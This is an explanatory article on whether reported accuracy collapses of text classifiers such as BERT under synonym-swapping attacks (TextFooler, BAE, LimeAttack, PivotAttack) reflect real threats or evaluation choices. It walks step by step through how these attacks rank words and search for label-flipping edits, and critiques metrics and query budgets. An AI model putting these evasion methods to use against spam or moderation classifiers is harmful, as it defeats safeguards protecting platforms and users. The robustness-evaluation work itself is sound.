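# Large reported drops in text classifier accuracy under minor edits: realistic threat or evaluation choice?

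## What the reported accuracy collapses claim

A text classifier is a model that gives each text one label from a fixed set, such as positive or negative for a review, or spam or not spam for an email. Researchers measure its accuracy on test texts that it did not see in training and whose correct labels they know. Since about 2018, a series of papers has reported that classifiers with very high accuracy mislabel nearly every test text after a program replaces some of the words with near-synonyms.

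*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) reported one of the best-known drops in accuracy. The researchers trained BERT, a Google language model, to tell positive Yelp reviews from negative ones, and it labelled 97.0% of a sample correctly. After they ran their word-swapping program, TextFooler, on the same reviews, BERT's accuracy fell to 6.6%.

Tossing a coin would get about half of the reviews right, so 6.6% is far worse than guessing. Accuracy can fall this low because the experiment searches for an error on each text separately, and one error is enough to count that text as wrong. The researchers start with a test text that the classifier labels correctly. The attack, which is the procedure that edits the text, changes a word, submits the new version to the classifier, checks the label, and repeats this until the label is wrong or there are no changes left to try. An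 edited text that the classifier gets wrong, although it got the original right, is called an adversarial example. At the end, the researchers count the texts that the classifier still labels correctly.

Jin and colleagues give an example from a negative film review: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." TextFooler replaced "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully", and the classifier's label changed from negative to positive. The classifier was a WordLSTM, an older and smaller kind of neural network than BERT. Most readers would still take the edited line as a complaint. Only three of its twelve words changed, so "a few words" is a fair description. That phrase is generous for the Yelp reviews, which averaged 152 words and had 13.9% of their words changed on average, or roughly 21 words per review.

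Results like this are still appearing. In *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, Wang and Lin (2025) ran TextFooler against BERT and two later models of the same family, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. On SST2, a collection of single sentences from film reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 91.54% to 6.59%, RoBERTa's from 93.79% to 7.80%, and DeBERTa's from 95.22% to 8.57%.

### Why an image can hide a change and a text cannot

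The experiment comes largely from image recognition. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" for pictures with a change too faint to see that altered a network's output. Nobody had to check whether the changed picture still showed the same thing, because a change that people cannot see cannot turn one object into another. The new output therefore had to be wrong.

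Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation of how a barely visible change to an image can make a network misclassify it. A computer stores an image as a long list of numbers, and the attacker shifts each number slightly in whichever direction raises the network's error. Each shift has little effect alone, but the effects of so many shifts add up. In the standard example, a network labels a photograph of a panda as a gibbon, with high confidence, after each number is shifted by about the smallest difference an ordinary image file can record.

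Words cannot be changed by tiny amounts, and Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) accepted in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* that a reader can perceive any change to a text. They were among the first to attack text classifiers by searching for synonyms. In one of their film reviews, replacing "terrible acting" with "horrific acting" and making a few similar swaps changed the classifier's answer from negative to positive. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) argued in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that if no two different texts are indistinguishable, it is unclear what an adversarial example in text is.

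Text therefore lacks the guarantee, available for images, that a successful attack leaves the correct label unchanged. *Elephant in the Room* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2020) requires only two things of an attack on an image classifier, that it fools the classifier and that the new picture looks like the old one. For text it adds two more conditions, that the edited text reads naturally and that its correct label has not changed. Without the last condition, attacking a review classifier would be trivial, because an attack could replace "amazing" with "awful" and count as a success when the classifier correctly changed its answer.

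Invisibility hardly figured in earlier work on evading classifiers. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces evasion of spam filters in its taxonomy of attacks back to work from 2004, nine years before the image papers. A spammer wants the message delivered and has no particular reason to keep it close to an earlier message that the filter caught. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that the field began to focus on small changes because of the surprising image findings, and that papers on defences then carried this focus into claims about security without asking whether real attackers are limited to small changes.

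### What counts as a minor edit

Any word change is visible, so each paper needs a limit on what counts as a small change, and these limits differ. Alzantot and colleagues let their attack change at most 20% of the words in a film review. They say that with a higher limit, more attacks would have succeeded but the texts would have been worse.

*Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) compared defences under one set of rules, but let attacks change up to 10% of the words in film reviews and 30% in news items. The limits differed because the reviews averaged 208 words and the news items 44, so an attack could change about 21 words in an average review and 13 in an average news item. The paper also observes that most attacks set no limit, and that some change every word in a sentence. TextFooler as published has no limit on the share of words changed either. It works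 down its list of words until the label changes or the list ends, and the 13.9% on Yelp is the share of words it changed in doing so.

At the other extreme, Morris and colleagues show a line from a film review where changing "film" to "films" changed BERT's answer. The phrase "minor changes" can cover both a one-letter edit and a 21-word edit, so readers cannot tell which kind a reported percentage refers to unless it is quoted with the rule for allowed edits.

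### The terms a reported result uses

The later checks need eight terms. The right-hand column gives their values for BERT on the Yelp reviews.

| Term | Meaning | BERT on Yelp under TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | The share of unedited test texts that the classifier labels correctly. | 97.0% |
| Accuracy under attack | The share of all test texts that the classifier still labels correctly after the attack has tried to edit each of them. | 6.6% |
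| Attack success rate | Successful attacks divided by attempted attacks. The count normally leaves out texts that the classifier already got wrong. | About 93%, calculated from the two figures above |
| Perturbation rate | The share of a text's words that the attack changed. | 13.9% on average |
| Query | One submission of a text to the classifier to see its answer. | 827 per review on average |
| Attack budget | What the attack may spend on one text: the number of edits, the number of queries and the feedback it sees. | No set limit on the share of words; up to 50 candidate synonyms for each word; the attack sees confidence scores |
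| Similarity constraint | An automatic rule that rejects an edit when a computed similarity score falls below a threshold. | A second model turns both texts into lists of numbers and scores how closely they agree |
| Threat model | A statement of who the adversary is, what they want, and what they can see and do. | An outsider who wants any wrong label, knows nothing of the model's internals and can query it |

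The names vary between papers. Jin and colleagues call the first two "original accuracy" and "after-attack accuracy". *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (2023), a paper on defences, uses "adversarial accuracy" for 100 minus the attack success rate. If the success rate leaves out texts the classifier already got wrong, adversarial accuracy is higher than the accuracy under attack.

The number of queries an attack is allowed matters most for reading a headline accuracy figure, because an attack with fewer queries finds fewer errors and makes the same classifier look more robust. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* makes this point, notes that the field had no agreed protocol for testing text classifiers, and sets no query limit so that the test is as hard as possible for the defence. Li and colleagues capped the queries, on the grounds that almost no model keeps a high accuracy when an attack may query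 it on a massive scale. Both choices are defensible, but the 6.6% figure describes BERT under one attack with a particular query allowance, and a different allowance would have given a different figure for the same model.

### Three questions behind one percentage

Readers can easily draw several conclusions at once from a sentence such as "accuracy fell from 97.0% to 6.6%", so it helps to separate three questions.

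1. Does an edit that causes an error exist for this text?
2. Could a real adversary find it?
3. Would ordinary editing by people produce it?

The experiment bears most directly on the first claim. A successful attack produces an edited text that the classifier labels incorrectly, provided the edit did not change the correct label. But the existence of one such text is a weak condition, because a text has so many possible versions. Suppose an attack may replace ten words in a review, and each has five acceptable synonyms. Including the original word, each place has six options, which gives just over 60 million versions of the review. If the classifier labels all but one of them correctly, an attack that finds the exception succeeds, and the review counts as misclassified.

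Worst cases can still be worth knowing about. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a failure, while a search aimed at failures may well find one. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) offers a similar reason for testing a self-driving car against hostile inputs even if nobody expects an attacker to try to crash it. A researcher with this motive can focus on only the first of the three questions.

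Answering the second question requires a threat model that matches a real adversary. TextFooler's adversary queries the classifier hundreds of times per review and sees its confidence each time. Xu and colleagues point out that in a more realistic setting the adversary may see only the label. A real adversary may also have options that the experiment excludes, such as writing a new text from scratch. Carlini and colleagues defend artificial tests on images on similar grounds, arguing that a model that fails against an attacker restricted to small changes will almost certainly fail against a more realistic one too. It is less clear how far this argument applies to text, because the attacker in the text experiments is more restricted than a real one in some respects and better equipped in others.

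The third question is how often a classifier gets a review wrong after people reword it, correct it or make typing errors with no classifier in mind. The 827 queries per review are few compared with 60 million, but they are weak evidence of how common errors are among unguided edits, because the classifier's own confidence scores guide the search. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) comes closer to an answer. In that study, people changed words by hand and fooled a classifier in about half of the cases, but they were trying to fool it, unlike someone polishing a restaurant review.

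A yes to the third question implies a yes to the first, but not the other way round. A result can correctly show that errors exist and still be wrong about what happens when people edit their texts. Carlini and colleagues argue that a study's purpose should decide its method, so a test of a spam filter against outside attackers will look very different from a test of the worst case in a car's vision system. Many accounts of accuracy collapses report the number without stating the purpose.

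### The checks, in order

A reader can evaluate such a claim in seven steps. The first four establish what the experiment found, and the last three establish how widely it applies.

1. Trace how the attack finds an error, and write down its budget: edits, queries and feedback.
2. Recompute the percentage, and check which test texts went into it and which the researchers left out.
3. Put the failed attacks back into the averages, since a perturbation rate or query count may cover only the texts on which the attack succeeded.
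4. Read the edited texts, or find out what human judges made of them, to see whether they still mean the same and still deserve the original label.
5. Compare the damage with what people's own edits do to the same classifier.
6. Name a real adversary, and compare what that person wants, sees and can do with the threat model of the test.
7. Look for the same test on current models, and on classifiers with a defence in place.

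## Trace how the attack finds an error, and what it may spend

The 6.6% accuracy for BERT on Yelp is the result of a search, so the first check is to follow that search on a single text. TextFooler first identifies the words that the classifier's answer depends on most, then replaces them with near-synonyms, one at a time.

### TextFooler on one short review

This example follows the procedure that Jin and colleagues published, but the review and the confidences are invented to show the arithmetic. The review is "Friendly staff, but the food was dreadful", and its correct label is negative. The classifier answers "negative" with a confidence of 0.92, which leaves 0.08 for "positive".

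TextFooler deletes each word in turn, submits the shortened review, and records how far the confidence in the correct label falls. An attacker who could see inside the classifier would not need this step, because the model's internals show directly which words matter. From outside, deletion is a workable substitute. The fall in confidence is the word's importance score:

I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w)

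X is the review, Y is its correct label, and F_Y is the classifier's confidence in that label. If deleting the word is already enough to change the answer to some other label Z, TextFooler adds the rise in confidence for Z:

I(w) = [F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w)] + [F_Z(X without w) − F_Z(X)]

With two labels, the confidences add up to 1, so the two brackets are equal and the second formula doubles the score. A word whose removal changes the label therefore goes to the top of the list.

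| Deleted word | Confidence in "negative" afterwards | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| dreadful | 0.30 (the label changes) | 0.62 + 0.62 = 1.24 |
| but | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| food | 0.89 | 0.03 |
| staff | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| was | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| the | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| Friendly | 0.98 | −0.06 |

TextFooler then excludes the function words ("but", "was" and "the"), since replacing them often breaks the grammar. That leaves "dreadful", "food", "staff" and "friendly", in that order. "Friendly" comes last because deleting it raises the classifier's confidence in the correct answer. So far the attack has used eight queries, one on the original review and one on each deletion.

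For "dreadful", TextFooler now fetches up to 50 near neighbours from a word-vector space, which gives each word a position as a row of numbers and has been adjusted so that synonyms lie close together. The neighbours might include "terrible", "appalling", "frightful", "dreadfully" and "horror". A part-of-speech filter removes the last two, an adverb and a noun. A second model then scores how similar the sentence is before and after each remaining swap, and TextFooler rejects any swap that scores below a threshold. Testing each candidate that is left takes one query.

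Suppose 20 candidates survive and none of them changes the label. TextFooler keeps the swap that lowers the confidence in "negative" the most. If "frightful" lowers it from 0.92 to 0.58, the review becomes "Friendly staff, but the food was frightful", and the attack moves on to "food". Suppose 15 candidates survive for that word. "Cuisine" lowers the confidence to 0.44 and "nourishment" lowers it to 0.39, so either one changes the label to positive. TextFooler now instead chooses, among the swaps that change the label, the one whose sentence scores as most similar in meaning, even if another lowers the confidence more. It settles on "Friendly staff, but the cuisine was frightful". The attack has changed two of the seven words and used 43 queries.

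TextFooler uses a greedy search, meaning it never goes back to a word it has dealt with. This is fast, but it can miss an error that a different early choice would have produced, so a failed attack does not prove that the review has no adversarial example. It can also change more words than necessary, because an early swap stays in the text even if a later swap alone would have been enough.

Anyone who wants to rerun the attack should also look at the code, because the paper's text and pseudocode describe the similarity check differently. In the text, the check compares the edited review with the original, but in the pseudocode it compares each new version with the one just before it. The second method would let a review drift further from the original in several small steps.

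### How much of the damage comes from the ranking

Jin and colleagues tested the ranking by having TextFooler attack words in random order instead, while choosing synonyms the same way and changing the same share of words. On MR, a collection of single-sentence film reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 86.0% to 68.3% with random order and to 11.5% with the ranking. On AG news items, it fell from 94.2% to 80.8% with random order and to 12.5% with the ranking.

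Most of the drop in accuracy therefore depends on knowing which words to attack. The random version chooses positions at random but still picks the synonym that hurts the classifier most at each one. Changing about one word in six this way lowered BERT's accuracy on MR by around 18 points, compared with around 75 points when the attack also chose the positions. Someone who rewords a review without consulting the classifier can't use it to choose either the positions or the synonyms.

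### Other attacks on the same classifier

Attacks differ in where they get replacement words and in how they search. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) describes two attacks that get their replacements from a masked language model, which fills in a hidden word from the words around it.

BERT-Attack uses BERT to propose 48 replacements for a word. It may change up to 40% of the words in a text, and its similarity constraint is very loose, with a threshold of 0.2 on a scale where identical sentences score 1. A replacement can fit the sentence and still mean something quite different from the original word. For example, "excellent" and "awful" both fit after "the food was".

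BAE also uses BERT to fill the gap and considers the top 50 suggestions. Its similarity threshold is much stricter, at 0.936.

The genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues keeps a population of edited versions of a text and, over many rounds, combines and alters the more promising ones. It can therefore explore several series of edits at once, while TextFooler follows only one. TextFooler still did better when Jin and colleagues compared the two on an LSTM classifier of full-length film reviews. It succeeded on 99.7% of the texts and changed 5.1% of the words, while the genetic attack succeeded on 97.0% and changed 14.7%.

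Hauser and colleagues ran several attacks against the same two BERT classifiers, one for AG news items and one for Yelp reviews under 80 words. The fourth attack, PWWS, takes synonyms from WordNet, a database of related words, and has no similarity constraint.

| Attack | Success rate on AG news | Success rate on Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 84.99% | 90.47% |
| PWWS | 64.95% | 92.23% |
| BERT-Attack | 79.43% | 93.47% |
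| BAE | 14.27% | 31.50% |

Each column tests a single classifier, which looks nearly helpless under one attack and fairly sturdy under another. BAE and BERT-Attack are closely related attacks, and the obvious difference between them is how similar the edited sentence must be to the original. Because each success rate depends on the edits the attack was allowed to make, BAE's low rate doesn't show that BERT is safe, nor does BERT-Attack's high rate show that it fails on harmless rewording. The ranking of the attacks also changes with the texts, since PWWS does better than TextFooler on Yelp and clearly worse on news.

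### Why repeated tries drive accuracy so low

A text counts as wrong if any one of the attack's edited versions causes an error, so the measured accuracy depends heavily on how many versions the attack may try.

Suppose that every edited version of a review has the same probability p of fooling the classifier, and that the outcomes are independent. The probability that q versions all fail to fool it is (1 − p)^q, so the probability of at least one success is:

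1 − (1 − p)^q

If p is 0.005, the classifier labels 199 of every 200 edited versions correctly. An attack then finds an error 5.4% of the time with 11 tries, 39.4% with 100, and 98.4% with 827, which is TextFooler's average number of queries per Yelp review. With 827 tries, a classifier's accuracy would fall from 97.0% on clean text to about 1.5%. Even if the classifier mislabeled only one edited version in a thousand, 827 tries would succeed on 56% of the reviews.

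The calculation shows only the direction of the effect, because TextFooler does not make independent random tries. On an average Yelp review of 152 words, it uses about 152 of its queries on deletions, none of which counts as a finished attempt. Almost all the rest test a version built on the best one found so far. Building on earlier results can uncover errors much rarer than one in 200. But many of the versions differ by a single word, so if one fails, the next probably will too.

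The calculation also wrongly treats all reviews alike. If one review in ten has no permitted edit that causes an error, accuracy under attack will never fall below about 10%, however many queries the attack makes. More queries lower accuracy only until the attack has found the errors that exist.

### Turn the edit budget into words

The next table shows the average percentage of words TextFooler changed when attacking BERT, converted to a number of words. Each number is the average share of words changed multiplied by the average text length, using figures from Jin and colleagues.

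| Texts | Average length in words | Share of words changed | Words changed, roughly | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR (single-sentence film reviews) | 20 | 16.7% | 3 | 166 |
| AG (news items) | 43 | 22.0% | 9 | 357 |
| Yelp reviews | 152 | 13.9% | 21 | 827 |
| IMDB (full film reviews) | 215 | 6.1% | 13 | 1,134 |
| Fake news (articles, real or fake) | 885 | 11.7% | 104 | 4,403 |

The attack replaces a smaller share of the words in news articles (11.7%) than in MR sentences (16.7%), but this amounts to about 104 words per article, compared with three per sentence. Few people would call 104 replacements a minor edit, though a reader might overlook them more easily in a long article than three in a short sentence. Both the percentage and the word count are useful, so a paper that gives only the percentage should also give the text length.

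The word counts are approximate because they come from multiplying the average text length by the average share of words changed. Suppose an attack changes 30% of a 20-word review (six words) and 5% of a 280-word review (14 words). The true average is ten changed words, but multiplying the average length (150) by the average share (17.5%) gives about 26. This method overstates the edits when long texts need a smaller share of their words changed than short ones. A paper can avoid the problem by reporting the number of changed words directly, preferably with the median and range.

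The number of edits also shows differences between classifiers that are barely visible in their final accuracy. On Yelp, TextFooler reduced WordCNN (a small, older network), WordLSTM, and BERT to below 7% accuracy. It changed about 13 words per review for WordCNN, 16 for WordLSTM, and 21 for BERT, so BERT took roughly two-thirds more changes than WordCNN. Queries rose in the same order, from 487 to 629 to 827.

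### What one changed word can do

The smallest budget is a single word. *LimeAttack* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from SST2, a collection of film-review sentences, in which the reviewer calls a film's acting, costumes and music "all astounding". The paper's attack replaced "astounding" with "staggering" and fooled BERT after 25 queries. Another attack replaced only "given" with "dispensed" in the same sentence and fooled BERT after 35 queries, but the new sentence no longer makes sense.

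The main experiments in the same paper come close to testing single-word edits systematically. Zhu and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it changed less than 10% of the words. Sentences in their MR sample averaged 18 words, so changing a second word in a sentence of that length would break the limit. Under this rule, TextFooler succeeded against BERT on 46.5% of the texts. Without a limit on the number of words changed, it succeeded on about 87%, calculated from the accuracies that Jin and colleagues report for MR. The comparison is loose because the two teams ran different implementations of TextFooler and may have counted successes differently. Still, it suggests that a limit of roughly one word prevents nearly half of the successful attacks but leaves the classifier far from robust.

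A percentage limit can rule out every edit to a short text. With a limit of 10%, an attack cannot change even one word in a nine-word sentence. For this reason, *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) used only SST2 sentences of more than ten words. We can infer little from such a sample about very short texts, such as search queries or one-line comments.

### Queries, and what each query reveals

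TextFooler uses the classifier's confidence to rank the words, and again to keep the most promising swap when none has changed the label yet. An attack with access only to labels usually gets no information from deleting one word, because the label almost never changes. An unchanged label also doesn't show whether a swap brought the classifier closer to an error.

Zhu and colleagues get around this by masking many random combinations of words and recording the label for each masked copy. They then fit a simple formula that predicts the label from the words still present:

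g(X) = θ₀ + θ₁·x₁ + θ₂·x₂ + … + θₙ·xₙ

Each x is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is masked. A word's importance is its weight θ, rather than the fall in confidence. The attack, called LimeAttack, then tries synonyms for the important words and carries up to ten edited versions forward at each step. Because it cannot measure how close each version is to fooling the classifier, it keeps some that are very similar to the original, some that are less similar, and some chosen at random.

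PivotAttack looks for a small group of words that keeps the classifier's label from changing. It masks other words at random while leaving the group intact, and checks how often the label stays the same. In the example sentence "shaping one great character interaction throughline", the word "great" did not preserve the label reliably enough by itself, but "great" and "character" together did. The attack may use up to 80% of its queries on this step, and then tries synonyms for the words in the group.

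Liang and colleagues compared PivotAttack with seven other label-only attacks, allowing each 100 queries per text. Against BERT on Yelp, the attacks succeeded on 5.8% to 9.7% of reviews. BERT's clean accuracy was 96.5%, so even the best attack would leave it at about 87%, if the success rate counts only texts that BERT originally classified correctly.

With the same 100 queries, the attacks succeeded more often on other texts, including 36.3% to 47.5% of the MR sentences and 29.6% to 39.7% of the questions from Yahoo's Q&A site. The MR sentences are short, which makes them easier to search with few queries. The Yahoo questions are as long as Yelp reviews, but the classifier has to choose among ten topics and gets only 79.1% right before any attack, so more of the texts probably start out close to an error.

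### Separating fewer queries from less feedback

The gap between this 87% and the 6.6% under TextFooler shouldn't be attributed to the missing confidence scores alone, because the label-only attacks also had far fewer queries and changed far fewer words. On Yelp, PivotAttack changed 1.0% of the words, or little more than one word per review, while TextFooler changed about 21 words.

Zhu and colleagues' results on MR let readers look at queries and feedback more or less separately. All four rows are for BERT, with less than 10% of the words changed.

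| Attack | What it sees | Queries per text | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LimeAttack | Label only | At most 100 | 29.2% |
| LimeAttack | Label only | At most 1,000 | 39.3% |
| LimeAttack | Label only | No limit; 821 on average | 47.6% |
| TextFooler | Confidence scores | No limit; 51 on average | 46.5% |

In the first three rows only the query limit changes, and removing it raises the success rate by 18 points. In the last two rows the success rates are almost equal, but the attack that sees only labels needs 16 times as many queries. Zhu and colleagues made six more comparisons between LimeAttack and TextFooler, on other classifiers and on news items. Success rates differed by at most about six points in either direction, while LimeAttack used between three and 21 times as many queries.

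On short texts, confidence scores mainly reduce the number of queries needed to find an error. An adversary who sees only labels can cause errors on about as many texts if queries are unlimited. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the scores, because the two attacks also search differently. LimeAttack follows up to ten versions of a text at once, which uses more queries but also finds errors that a greedy search would miss. A better test would run the same search method with and without the scores.

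For long reviews, however, a limit of 100 queries is severe in itself. The Yelp reviews in the PivotAttack experiments averaged 133 words, and TextFooler needs one query per word just to rank the words. On a typical review it would run out of queries before trying a single synonym, even with full access to the confidence scores, so the limit is enough to explain why TextFooler's result could not appear in that experiment. The attacks that Liang and colleagues compared were all label-only, so how much the scores would help an attack designed for 100 queries is an open question.

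Results can also differ when the query budget is the same. With 100 queries against BERT on MR, LimeAttack succeeded on 29.2% of the texts in its original paper and on 40.1% in tests by Liang and colleagues. The two teams used different copies of BERT and different limits on how many words an attack may change. A difference of a few percentage points between attacks tested in different papers is therefore weak evidence that one is stronger.

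Zhu and colleagues defend the limit of 100 queries as realistic because a free service for running models typically allows 200 queries per minute. But that service limits queries per minute, not per text, so an adversary could make TextFooler's 827 queries on a Yelp review in just over four minutes. That delay would hardly matter to someone with one message to get through, though it would matter to someone who wants to alter thousands of reviews.

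### A small budget can make a defence look better than it is

A small budget flatters any classifier, and this matters most when a paper uses one to show that a defence works.

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, demonstrated this on a retriever, a model that scores how relevant a passage is to a search query. A retriever is not a text classifier, because it doesn't assign labels, but the attacks on it search in a similar way. The researchers made crude changes to irrelevant passages, such as inserting, deleting or swapping letters and words, until each passage ranked first for the query. They ran the attack on an ordinary retriever and on one they had trained to resist such changes.

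The smaller of the two searches kept up to eight versions at a time, tried eight variants of each, and stopped after 128 steps. The larger one kept 16 versions, tried 16 variants of each, and ran for up to 512 steps, so it could test up to 16 times as many candidates.

| Retriever | Success rate, smaller search | Success rate, larger search |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 72.16% | 99.66% |
| Trained to resist such changes | 9.28% | 78.01% |

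A paper that reported only the smaller search could claim that the defence cuts successful attacks from 72% to 9%. With the larger search, more than three-quarters of attacks on the defended model succeed. The defence makes errors harder to find, but many remain.

When the larger budget lets nearly every attack succeed, the success rate is too high to distinguish better models from worse ones. Tamber and colleagues therefore also report the average number of steps, counting each failed attack as 512. Compared with the undefended model, a milder version of the same defence lowered the larger search's success rate only slightly, from 99.7% to 94.8%, but it raised the average number of steps from 63 to 161.

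These edits were very extensive. In one example, a passage about trees ranked first for a query about caffeine only after 407 changes, which had turned its second half into gibberish. Allowing this many changes helps test whether a defence removes errors or only hides them from a weak search, but it doesn't show what a person could send without anyone noticing.

### Ask for a curve instead of a single percentage

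Since both small and large budgets can mislead, a paper should plot accuracy under attack against the number of queries and, separately, against the number of changed words. Zhu and colleagues do part of this by plotting success against the query limit. They argue that results at low and high limits together give a fuller picture, though they consider the low limits more practical. For LimeAttack against BERT on SST2, the success rate was 27.8% with 100 queries, 36.5% with 1,000 and 42.5% with 2,000. Twenty times as many queries raised the rate by about half, and it was still rising at the highest limit.

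The curve for queries starts at the clean accuracy, before the attack has submitted any edited text. If it drops steeply at the start, errors are easy to find and even a strict query limit offers little protection. If it declines slowly, errors exist but take many queries to find, so a limit may help. The height of a flat stretch at the end shows what share of texts this attack cannot break with the edits it is allowed, although another attack might do better. The curve for edits shows how much accuracy is left after one changed word, two, and so on.

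The curves require almost no extra work for an attack like TextFooler, which changes one word at a time and stops at the first success. Researchers only need to log the queries and changed words for each successful attack. They can then count how many attacks succeeded within 50 queries, 100, or any other limit, without running the attack again. They can also count how many succeeded within one, two or five changed words. This may understate the damage at small word limits, because a search designed to change only one word would try every position before giving up. PivotAttack's search depends on the total number of queries allowed, so it needs a separate run for each query limit.

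Each curve's label should also state what feedback the attack sees, which replacements count as acceptable, and any limit on edits or queries that stays fixed along the curve. The 6.6% accuracy for BERT on Yelp would then be the endpoint of a curve for an attack that sees confidence scores and has no fixed limit on queries or changed words. That endpoint is not at the averages of 827 queries and 21 changed words, because some reviews needed more. An attack that had to stop at 827 queries would have left BERT's accuracy above 6.6%.

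## Recompute the percentage and check which texts were used

A figure such as 6.6% is one count of texts divided by another, and papers differ in which count they divide by. If the clean accuracy and the accuracy under attack come from the same texts, a reader can use them to recompute most of the figures a paper reports.

### Three readings of "a drop of over 90%"

Let A be the clean accuracy and B the accuracy under attack, both in percent. "The attack cut accuracy by over 90%" can refer to any of these quantities:

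- percentage points lost: A − B
- share of correct answers lost: 100 × (A − B) / A
- share of all texts wrong after the attack: 100 − B

The table applies them to three of the results that Jin and colleagues report for TextFooler.

| Classifier and texts | A to B | Points lost | Share of correct answers lost | Share wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT on Yelp | 97.0% to 6.6% | 90.4 | 93.2% | 93.4% |
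| BERT on MR | 86.0% to 11.5% | 74.5 | 86.6% | 88.5% |
| WordCNN on MR | 78.0% to 2.8% | 75.2 | 96.4% | 97.2% |

For BERT on Yelp, the share of correct answers lost and the percentage points of accuracy lost are nearly equal, because BERT got only 3% of the reviews wrong before the attack. The more errors a classifier makes before the attack, the more these two figures differ. For WordCNN on MR, "a drop of over 90%" is true of the share of correct answers lost but not of the percentage points lost.

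Comparing classifiers by points lost can also hide a real difference between them. On MR, BERT and WordCNN lost almost the same number of points, but WordCNN started at only 78% accuracy and lost nearly all of it. After the attack, BERT still labelled about four times as many sentences correctly as WordCNN did.

### "Attack success rate" has several definitions

*SemRoDe* (Formento, Feng and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a defence, uses the usual definition of attack success rate, which leaves out texts the classifier already had wrong. In its run of TextFooler, BERT's accuracy on MR fell from 86.0% to 13.8%. The success rate was 83.95%, which equals the share of correct answers lost (72.2 / 86.0).

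*TextDecepter* (Saxena, 2020), which presents a label-only attack, defines the success rate as clean accuracy minus accuracy under attack. BERT's accuracy on MR fell from 90.4% to 42.3%, so the success rate should be 48.1 points. The results table doesn't follow this definition and instead lists 53.2, which is 48.1 as a percentage of 90.4.

Zhu and colleagues print a formula for LimeAttack that divides the number of texts misclassified after the attack by the number of texts in the whole dataset. It counts texts that the classifier already misclassified before the attack as successes.

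An invented example shows how much the choice matters for a weak classifier. Suppose an attack makes each of two classifiers mislabel half of the texts it originally labelled correctly.

| | Strong classifier | Weak classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 98% | 60% |
| Accuracy under attack | 49% | 30% |
| Success rate as Saxena defines it | 49 | 30 |
| Success rate as Formento and colleagues define it | 50% | 50% |
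| Success rate under the formula of Zhu and colleagues | 51% | 70% |

Saxena's definition makes the weak classifier look more robust than the strong one, while Zhu and colleagues' formula makes it look much more fragile. Under that formula, even an attack that never changed a word would score 40% against the weak classifier. Leaving out texts the classifier already got wrong is the fairest of the three methods, but it tests each classifier on a different set of texts, and a weak classifier's set probably contains fewer difficult ones.

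Simple arithmetic can sometimes show which definition a paper used. Zhu and colleagues attacked BART, a language model from 2019, on 100 MR texts and report a clean accuracy of 87.0% and a success rate of 42.0%. No whole number of successes out of the 87 correctly classified texts gives 42.0%, since 36 gives 41.4% and 37 gives 42.5%. So they seem to have divided by all 100. If the 13 original errors count as successes, as the formula implies, the attack caused 29 new errors and BART's accuracy fell to 58%. If they don't count, it caused 42 new errors and accuracy fell to 45%.

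A column can also have the wrong heading. An appendix to the same paper lists success rates of 1.0%, 0.6% and 8.2% against three classifiers on MR for an attack that sees their confidence scores. These figures are probably accuracies under attack, because TextFooler, which also sees the scores, succeeded on 46.5% to 65.8% of the texts against the same kinds of classifier.

### TextFooler's full results

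Jin and colleagues tested three classifiers on five collections of texts. Each cell gives the clean accuracy and then the accuracy under attack, in percent.

| Texts | WordCNN | WordLSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 78.0 to 2.8 | 80.7 to 3.1 | 86.0 to 11.5 |
| IMDB | 89.2 to 0.0 | 89.8 to 0.3 | 90.9 to 13.6 |
| Yelp | 93.8 to 1.1 | 96.0 to 2.1 | 97.0 to 6.6 |
| AG news | 91.5 to 1.5 | 91.3 to 3.8 | 94.2 to 12.5 |
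| Fake news | 96.7 to 15.9 | 94.0 to 16.4 | 97.8 to 19.3 |

According to the paper's introduction, the attack brings the accuracy of "almost all target models in all tasks to below 10%". In this table, nine of the 15 results are below 10%, including only one of the five for BERT. The researchers also attacked models that classify whether one sentence follows from another, and all nine of those results are below 10%. The total is therefore 18 of 24, or three-quarters, so "almost all" is somewhat overstated. The paper's later statement that accuracy always falls below 15%, except on fake news, is more careful and accurate.

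The popular version of the claim, that accuracy fell from over 90% to under 10%, fits five of the 15 results: all three classifiers on Yelp, plus WordCNN and WordLSTM on AG news. Yelp is BERT's most dramatic result, not a typical one. But BERT's average over the five collections still fell from 93.2% to 12.7%, so quoting the average instead changes the claim very little.

The fake news row also combines two labels with different results. Jin and colleagues found it easy to make a classifier call a real article fake, but much harder to make it call a fake article real, which is what someone spreading fake news would want. If half of the sample was fake and the attack made BERT misclassify every real article, BERT still recognised about 39% of the fake ones. Papers should therefore report accuracy for each label separately.

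Jin and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 99.9% for BERT on the fake news test set, which allows for two or three errors in about 2,000 articles. On the 1,000 articles they attacked, clean accuracy was 97.8%, or 22 errors. No selection from that test set could contain so many errors, so either the classifier or the texts must have differed between the two measurements. The paper doesn't explain the gap. It is too small to change the conclusion, but it shows that the attacked texts may not match the test set a paper describes.

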